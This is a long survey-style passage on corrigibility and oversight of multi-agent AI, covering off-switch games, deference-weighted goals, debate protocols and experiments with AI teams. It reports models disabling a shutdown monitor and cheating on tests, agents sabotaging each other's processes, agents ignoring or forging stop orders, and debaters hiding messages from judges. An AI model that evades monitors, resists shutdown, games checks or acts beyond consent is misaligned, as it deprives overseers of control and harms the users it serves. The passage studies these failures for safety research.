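Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study a similar question with a different kind of uncertainty. Each of two agents either picks one of two ordinary moves or asks the human to choose for it. The agents don't know which of two payoff tables applies, but the human does. When asked, the human picks the best available move with probability p and the worst otherwise. The system counts as corrigible only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which both agents ask.

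The results depend on whether the agents can interfere with each other. In what Dable-Heath and colleagues call a monotone game, each agent has the same best move whatever the other does. Their example is two industrial robots that don't know which of two resources to process. If the agents are unsure which of two monotone games they are playing, both ask the human when they are uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough, as the off-switch game would suggest.

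In a harmonic game such as rock-paper-scissors, each agent's best move depends on the other's. When the agents are unsure whether their game is monotone or harmonic, both still ask the human under some beliefs. But over part of the range, an agent becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues interpret the uncertainty about the game as agents not knowing whether their interests conflict. A better-informed overseer is therefore not a reliable fix when agents may be competing.

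They also analyse a defender facing an attacker, where only the defender can ask a human for help. Suppose the right move is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and the defender is 60% sure which is right. Trusting its own judgement has an expected value of 6, and asking has an expected value of 10p, where p is the probability that the human is right. The defender therefore asks if p is above 60%. Their theorem states the general condition as two inequalities. It follows that if the human is always right, the defender asks whenever it is uncertain which move is better. If the human chooses at random, the defender never strictly prefers asking, and if the human always picks the worse move, it never asks.

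A designer could use these results to choose beliefs that keep a small system corrigible. The calculation gets much harder with more agents or more moves, and Dable-Heath and colleagues expect agents in larger systems to ask the human for advice less often, because they would learn less from it. They also note that agents that keep learning might come to hold beliefs outside the corrigible range. Christiano's scheme retrains its agents in every round, so this risk would recur each time.

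### Ranking deference above the task

In all these games, agents wait because they are uncertain, and a sufficiently confident agent stops waiting. Nayebi builds deference into the agent's values instead. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, in this order of priority:

1. *Deference:* +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access:* a penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
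3. *Truthfulness:* +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution:* a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. *Task:* the ordinary reward, which must lie between −B and B.

The weights have to be far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a violation. For example, if B = 1 and the smallest caution penalty above zero is 0.5, then weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's inequalities. An agent that waits but does as badly as possible on everything else scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. An agent that acts without approval and does as well as possible on everything else scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better.

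Nayebi's first theorem is that in a single round, every optimal agent of this kind waits, leaves the off-switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and pursues its task only within those limits. This holds whatever private information the agent and the human have, unlike in the original game. If developers learn the five terms from data, the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the total error in learning and planning. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so a total error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of up to 3.2%.

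The same inequality applies to the multi-agent off-switch game, which Nayebi doesn't analyse. The deference term depends only on the agent's own choice, so waiting remains best whatever the other agents do and however their effects combine, provided the joint payoff also stays between −B and B. A group of such agents would therefore be corrigible in Agrawal and colleagues' sense even without additivity. But a person overseeing 85 such agents would have at least 85 requests to approve, and a country that deployed one in the cyber crisis would get a payoff of 2 instead of 3 if its rival's system acted.

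Approval also doesn't ensure a good result. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, using the example of an overseer who approves everything, including harmful actions. The proof that the design benefits the human assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever the expected result is worse than shutdown.

A further theorem covers agents that act over a fixed number of rounds and can create sub-agents. It bounds the chance that an agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The bound is again proportional to the error, but it also grows with the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, which has one term per round, where γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one round later. If γ = 0.9, the sum is about 17 for ten rounds and about 340,000 for 100, so a long task needs extremely small errors. The margins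 between the weights must also exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi shows that no choice of weights achieves this if γ is 0.5 or more, so the designer then has to cap the rewards.

The theorem also models gradual loss of control with a meter from 0 to 1. Each action adds an amount the designer sets according to its risk, plus some noise. This comes close to what went wrong in the hospital, but the guarantee is weak. If the agent commits no violations, the chance that the meter ever exceeds λ over T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For ten rounds and λ = 0.5, that bound is 98.8%. The meter also adds up the risks of separate actions, so it can't represent a penalty clause and an expired licence that become obstructive only when combined.

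Soares and colleagues required that any agents a corrigible agent creates be corrigible too. Nayebi meets this requirement by definition, since the action that creates a sub-agent gives it the same five terms and weights. This is a sensible design rule, but the theorem assumes it rather than deriving it. The theorem also doesn't cover combining the sub-agents' answers. Suppose the board can stop the work either through the supplier or through the hospital's technicians, and two agents each propose a measure that closes a different one of these routes. Each agent compares its own measure with doing nothing and expects the other route to stay open, so neither incurs a switch-access penalty. If the agents acted in turn and the later one knew about the earlier measure, the later one would incur the penalty.

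Agents that an attacker has altered may not keep the five terms. Nayebi proves that no program can check every such agent. For any program, someone could build an agent that misbehaves only if the program stops, so a perfect checker could decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult the records of an amplification or debate protocol. The proof rules out a single checker that works for all agents and all time, but developers may still be able to prove a particular system safe.

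Nayebi shows that a program can check an agent in a reasonable time if the number of steps is limited. The program simulates the agent repeatedly and estimates how often it commits a violation. The agent could be an entire tree, in which case the program would test the recombined system directly and nobody would have to reason from the parts to the whole. But this would require simulating the hospital, its suppliers and its board. The procedure in the proof also passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one in four, although the theorem defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation. It would almost certainly pass an agent that commits a violation in one run out of 1,000.

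### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes an existing goal and rewrites it so that the agent has no reason to resist changes to it. Here a goal is corrigible if the agent would choose the same actions even if updates sent through the designated channels could never take effect. The method has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any such update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways.
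2. Score each action by what it would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it actually does.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.
4. Have the agent maximise only the score of its current action, and give it that score before the action takes effect.

Suppose a robot has to reach a target, and its direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A detour lets it press a button that disables the tile. The following numbers, including a bonus of 0.1, are invented for illustration.

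| The robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by refusing to shut down. If its designers only forbade refusal, it would press the button instead. Under the transformed goal, it does best by going directly to the target and accepting shutdown if asked.

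The main theorem is that this works for every "basic" goal, meaning one under which having a particular goal isn't valuable for its own sake. The theorem also guarantees that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update. This performance guarantee assumes that the same action has the same results whatever goal the agent has. That might not be true if people treat corrigible agents differently, though they would probably cooperate with them more. The method also doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates in ways that lose it nothing, so designers have to make sure that disrupting the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

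In a simulation like the robot example, the trained agent accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in two versions of the environment. The maximum was about 90%, because the request didn't always come. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. *Corrigibility Transformation* also tests three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. When the instructions gave them the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, even though the monitor was likely to shut them down for it.

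An extension of the theorem covers agents that the original agent creates. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any action that would create an agent without a corrigible goal, or one that might in turn create such agents. The penalty must exceed the range of possible scores. If scores run from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 puts even the best such action below the worst alternative. The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, so it loses nothing by making them corrigible. According to the theorem, the resulting goal is corrigible and never favours creating incorrigible agents, but this assumes a known list of the actions that would create them. *Corrigibility Transformation* leaves a full definition of those actions to later work and suggests a rough criterion for now, which is whether an action trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

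Like Nayebi's theorem, this one applies to newly created agents, not to recombined answers. If a single agent planned the hospital's whole move, and the board's orders were its designated channel, the transformation would remove its reason to guard against a pause. The agent might still choose an efficient measure, such as the single vote, that makes a pause harder as a side effect. *Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges this limitation. Splitting the task weakens even this limited protection, because the node that chooses precautions would be preventing a pause as its assignment, not to protect its goal. With a transformed goal, the node would let its developers change that goal at any time. Until they did, it would recommend the same precautions as before, because the theorem guarantees that the transformation doesn't reduce its performance.

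## Can an argument be trusted if each step is checked separately?

People who split up a task for oversight want the system to be corrigible, but they also want its answers to be correct and its agents to be honest, meaning that the agents report what they believe. Researchers have made more progress on correctness and honesty than on corrigibility, partly because a yes-or-no answer is easy to mark right or wrong. Much of their theory concerns debate.

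### One path through the tree

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person decides which one won. In the recursive form, one debater supports a claim with several subclaims, and the other picks a subclaim to dispute. The first debater then supports that subclaim with further ones, and the process repeats until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

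Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

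Amplification answers every subquery in its tree, while the judge of a debate examines a single path. If each claim has four subclaims and the tree has ten levels below the top, the bottom level has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 claims, and the judge looks at one. Checking a single path works only if the honest debater knows which branch contains the mistake. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can reach correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

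### A flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported the results in 2020. They found several problems they could fix. In one, a debater could make only true claims that together gave a false impression, which left the opponent with no false claim to dispute. *Debate update* describes the solution, which was to let the opponent dispute whether the claims together support the answer. The hospital's tree had no such step, so nobody could raise that objection to its answers about schedules and interruptions, which were all true.

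They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number N is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can use quick tests to show that N isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to √N into 100 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, and she can choose the ranges so that each claim is about equally likely to be the false one.

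Her opponent, Bob, knows the argument has a flaw, but he would have to factor N to find it. If he picks a range at random, he has a one in 100 chance of picking the right one. Alice then splits that range into 100 smaller ones, and his chance of picking correctly both times is one in 10,000. Nearly every step the judge could examine is correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so his failure to find the false range means little. But they built similar arguments without this weakness for all the physics questions they were studying, such as one about a ball on a string. They do this by picking a subclaim that is substantial enough to support the debater's answer, probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After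 many repetitions, a debater defending a wrong answer has plenty of false but plausible claims to build on.

The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. A dishonest opponent can respond to a long honest argument by insisting that it contains an error, while admitting to not knowing where. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely and another who thinks it is likely. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search would find them if the argument is small, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe this may limit amplification as well as debate.

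### A hundred steps at 99%

If an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same calculation applies to a tree that one bad node can spoil. To be 90% confident in the whole argument, a judge would need to be about 99.9% confident in each step. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

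The 37% figure depends on the steps being independent. In every row of this table, each step is 99% likely to be right.

| How the errors are related | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| The steps fail independently | 37% |
| Exactly one step is wrong, and it could be any of them | 0% |
| All the steps are right or all are wrong, with a 1% chance of the latter | 99% |

Alice's argument about N belongs in the middle row. A judge who examines one step at a time can't tell which row applies, even with a perfect estimate of each step's probability, because no single step contains information about how the steps are related.

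### Judging film reviews step by step

Ought (2020) ran an experiment in which people judged arguments one step at a time. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using a few subclaims and short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four judges assessed every step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

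The experiment covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it rejected the other 14 true claims. After seeing the data, Ought had picked the settings that gave this result, namely how to combine the judges' estimates for a step and how high the combined estimate had to be. Under two other settings, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

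Some mistakes concerned the link between steps. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. It rested on two true subclaims, that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations. In another case, two quotations about "kids" and "brats" seemed to show that a group of activists were at high school. Details scattered through the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation did.

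Requiring every step to pass is also more lenient than it looks. If a step passes when it is at least 50% likely to be right, an argument with four steps that are each 60% likely to be right would pass, although the chance that all four are right is only 13% if they are independent.

Separate checking does better when the items don't depend on each other. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had AI judges grade attempts to replicate research papers and compared their verdicts with those of experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.8's agreement with the experts was 0.60 when it judged 116 criteria in one call and 0.79 when it judged them across several calls. Giving the single call the same total computing budget didn't help. However, every call still received the entire submission,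 and each criterion earned its own mark, so no conclusion depended on all 116 verdicts being right.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover-estimator debate, changes what the opponent has to do. Bob no longer needs to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. The debate goes as follows:

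1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if an outcome drawn at random with Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. She also declares whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
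4. The protocol draws a set of answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the original claim. If Bob's new estimates conflict with his old one in the direction Alice named, she gains on average and he loses the same amount.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.
6. At the bottom of the tree, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities in working out the reward.

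The possible rewards grow with every round, so a debater who catches a lie late in the debate gains more than they had lost because of it.

In the example of the large number, Bob can say that N is certainly not prime and that each of the 100 ranges has a 1% chance of containing its factor. These estimates are consistent because he can also say that exactly one range contains it, as in the middle row of the table. Alice can choose any range, but she doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't predict the direction of Bob's error better than chance and gains almost nothing from her false answer.

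The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the tree, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors.

- *Honest arguments win.* If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- *Dishonest arguments don't pay.* For any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small allowance.

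For example, with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 0.0031 plus η. So if Alice must commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his best response, she does best by answering nearly every question correctly. This guarantee holds on average and doesn't settle who is right in a particular debate.

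The difference between these two rewards is small, so η has to be smaller still, and halving η quadruples the bound on Bob's computing effort. The bound also grows by a factor of eight with each extra subclaim per step. For the guarantee to be useful, Alice therefore can't present 100 ranges at once and would have to keep splitting ranges in half. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and developers would have to hope that training finds a strategy as good. For this kind of reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on overseeing capable systems.

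The original version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the proof fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they co-authored the revised version of July 2026.

### Which arguments are stable

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related.

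Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning this would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. The errors are hardest to notice when they are spread evenly, so that each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, which makes ρ 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of 99 subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it. When that error is equally likely to be in any subclaim, each has only a 1 in 99 chance of being wrong. Then ρ is 99, the number of subclaims, and the guarantee is about as weak as if Bob had picked branches at random.

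Stability therefore rules out many correct arguments, including most mathematical proofs, where a single bad step invalidates the result. If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one, and they would rather reject both. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and debate only the rest.

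In October 2026, several of the same researchers published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them (ρ). If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

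If Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her but a majority don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, and picking one of the 66 at random finds a wrong one about a quarter of the time. If she claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, so she loses because her argument is too fragile. Bob doesn't have to work out which papers are bad in either case.

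When Alice's answer is false, each debate exposes her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), that is one in 64, so about 190 debates would catch her 95% of the time. Checking the entire tree would mean examining 99³ = 970,299 claims. The 1/ρᵈ bound holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't use knowledge of how people reach them. The difficulty with long chains of necessary steps therefore applies to all such protocols. Any substantial improvement would require a better argument for the same conclusion or a further assumption about the judge.

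### Debates with current models

Recent experiments have tested whether an opponent helps a weaker judge. They used simpler debates, in which the judge reads the whole exchange, so they don't show whether recursion works.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

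*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests a possible reason for such differences. A critic helped the judge in three of the five pairs of models tested on programming and logic puzzles. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. The paper acknowledges that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

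Debate can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong solutions, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training with solutions graded against the correct answers gave 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win almost every debate by writing at length.

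The theorems assume a judge without such weaknesses. Nayebi noted in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) that debate requires correct and unbiased human judgements. A person who is right 57.6% of the time after a debate is far less reliable than the judge the theorems assume at the bottom of the tree.

### Correct answers and systems that can stop

Even a perfect debate theorem would guarantee only correct answers, and correctness neither implies corrigibility nor follows from it. The answers in the hospital's tree were correct, yet its plan was hard to stop. A planner that got the costs wrong and chose a bad schedule might still halt as soon as the board asked and leave the old records system running. In both debate protocols, the payoffs depend only on the claims and probabilities the debaters give, so they don't reward a debater for accepting correction.

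A debater can even pursue other aims while winning honestly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse an earlier protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities, each of which must be accurate only to within a margin. By shifting its reports inside that margin, the debater can pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing the verdict. Holland and colleagues propose a check for shifts that persist over many rounds, which limits this particular strategy.

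Debate could still help to protect the board if somebody asked directly about its control. The question "Could the board pause this plan after any weekend, within a day and at a cost of at most 1% of the budget?" has a true answer, and the debaters would have good reason to look for the penalty clause. But if Alice argues for a yes by claiming that each of 100 precautions is harmless, her argument has ρ = 100 and misses harm that comes from combinations. If she instead claims that a pause would work after each of the eight weekends, ρ is 8.

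A plan with several ways to stop can be both safer and easier to verify. Suppose the plan gives the board five separate ways to pause the move after each weekend, each sufficient on its own. For a single weekend, the claim that at least one of them works has ρ = 1, because it is false only if all five fail. The hospital would still need someone to ask the question, and someone with the authority to reject the plan if the answer was no.

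## What happens in real teams of AI agents?

Researchers have begun to measure what happens when current AI models share a task. Most of their experiments test care (whether a team notices a harm) and coordination (whether its members' work fits together). Far fewer test corrigibility, which is a separate matter because how careful a team is doesn't determine whether it will halt when asked.

### Nine agents build a sepsis classifier

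*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made of copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases requires treating at least 27 people, which costs at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient.

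In the basic team, a project manager split the work into eight modules and gave each to a different programmer. The programmers couldn't message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

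The models ranked differently on another task, which was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which misinformation attracted the most readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't use tests of the single model, or even tests of the same team on a different task, to predict how safely a team will act.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Each agent kept to its own module and left the safety of the whole program to others. To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents beat teams by 24 points, but by only 4 points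 after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task and 16% on the news task, where the result could be due to chance. Neither figure is a causal estimate, because the researchers assigned team structures at random but only observed the behaviours.

They also tried several remedies. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points.

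| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was the manager's written statement of what the finished system had to do to be safe. Together they were the most reliable remedy, although on the news task they closed only about two-thirds of the gap, and the lead alone barely helped. The document seems to have made each agent more cautious within its own module, but it didn't make agents test more or notice more harm.

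Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help on either task, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help on the sepsis task either. This fits the hospital example, in which every node would have agreed that the board should stay in control but none had the job of checking. The lead, by contrast, had both the job of checking and the power to act on what it found.

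The study covers only Claude models and treats the single agent's choice as correct. No one in the study told a team to stop or change its program, so it measures care rather than corrigibility.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, is slightly more relevant. Teams of agents wrote business proposals for clients, some of whom wanted something unethical. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. Christiano's case for amplification relies on corrigible agents noticing drift and correcting it. In these teams, an agent could notice a problem and object, but its objection had no effect because the others didn't need its consent.

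### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams at least had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person and have to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on 77 scenarios in four settings. In each scenario, they compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator serving everyone.

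Teams generally did worse than the coordinator, even when their agents could message one another. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator 64%. When programmers' agents had to get code changes merged before a deadline, teams achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. At the clinic, where urgent patients needed same-day appointments, teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases and the coordinator in 84.3%.

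The causes differed between settings. In the budget setting, agents in larger teams often did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four but only 10% in teams of 16. Agents built on the OpenAI and Alibaba models also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's. At the clinic, teams that failed often had the information they needed. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases.

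The fourth setting is the most relevant to correction. Groups of users had their agents place a shared food order or make a booking, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, somebody sent this request to the agent that placed the order. But only 47% to 67% of runs had the request in that agent's working context before it ordered. When the request arrived in time, the final order followed it in 56% to 68% of runs, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't. An instruction to stop could also arrive too late, even if no agent resisted it.

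Putting one agent in charge of placing the order didn't help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs, 47% succeeded with one agent in charge, compared with 46% with no change. A software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the success rate to 73%. At the clinic, by contrast, better instructions were enough to raise Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, above the coordinator.

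### Does the structure matter more than the models?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that a team's safety depends on who sees whose output and in what order, not on the models' size or alignment. They had four agents with fixed roles, such as regulator and risk manager, decide on 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents worked in sequence, and the experiment covered all 24 possible orders. With a small model, changing the order alone moved the approval rate from 67% to above 95%. With much larger models, the rate still moved by at least 14 points, and later agents almost never departed from the first agent's decision.

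The effect of order disappeared when the agents decided separately and a judge combined their votes. But the small model, acting as judge, approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. A larger model as judge approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit. So the experiment itself shows that the model matters, which contradicts the strong form of the claim.

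A rough comparison using Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggests that whether the choice of model or the arrangement of agents matters more depends on the task. On the sepsis task, the model explained 5% of the variation in safety scores and the arrangement explained another 16%. On the news task, the model explained 24% and the arrangement 6%.

Other experiments hold the structure fixed and change only the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of a model that were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing at first about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes. But 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and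 Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene.

In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports that two commercial coding agents became less safe when they delegated work to a weaker model, but not when they delegated to one as capable as themselves.

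Bajaj and colleagues are right that testing models individually isn't enough to certify a team. The evidence doesn't support the further claim that a team's structure determines the outcome whatever the models are like. A developer has to test the particular combination of models, structure and task.

### Does a stop order reach the whole team?

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a stop order given to a coordinating agent reaches its subagents and ends their work. Tests of single agents show what each agent in such a team might do.

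In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished programming work and asked seven models to respond, 63,000 times in all. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on three sets of tasks. A few models accounted for most of the failures, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, at 11.7%. Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine but kept working, often in order to finish the task.

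If each agent in a team of 85 independently ignored a stop order 1.4% of the time, at least one would keep working 70% of the time.

A subagent also has to judge whether a stop order is genuine, because it usually hears from another agent and not from the operator. The signature check was meant to solve this problem. When Biyani and colleagues removed it, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. They also hid fake stop orders in files the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake orders, while Qwen obeyed none. Without a way to verify the sender, a model that readily obeys its operator may also obey anyone who can plant text in a document.

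Where the order appears can also affect how agents respond. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent halt notices to agents that were partway through checking a server. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, didn't stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice when it came at the end of a command's output. When it came as a message in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but finished the job anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. A program outside the model successfully detected the notice and ended the run in all 120 trials, across six models.

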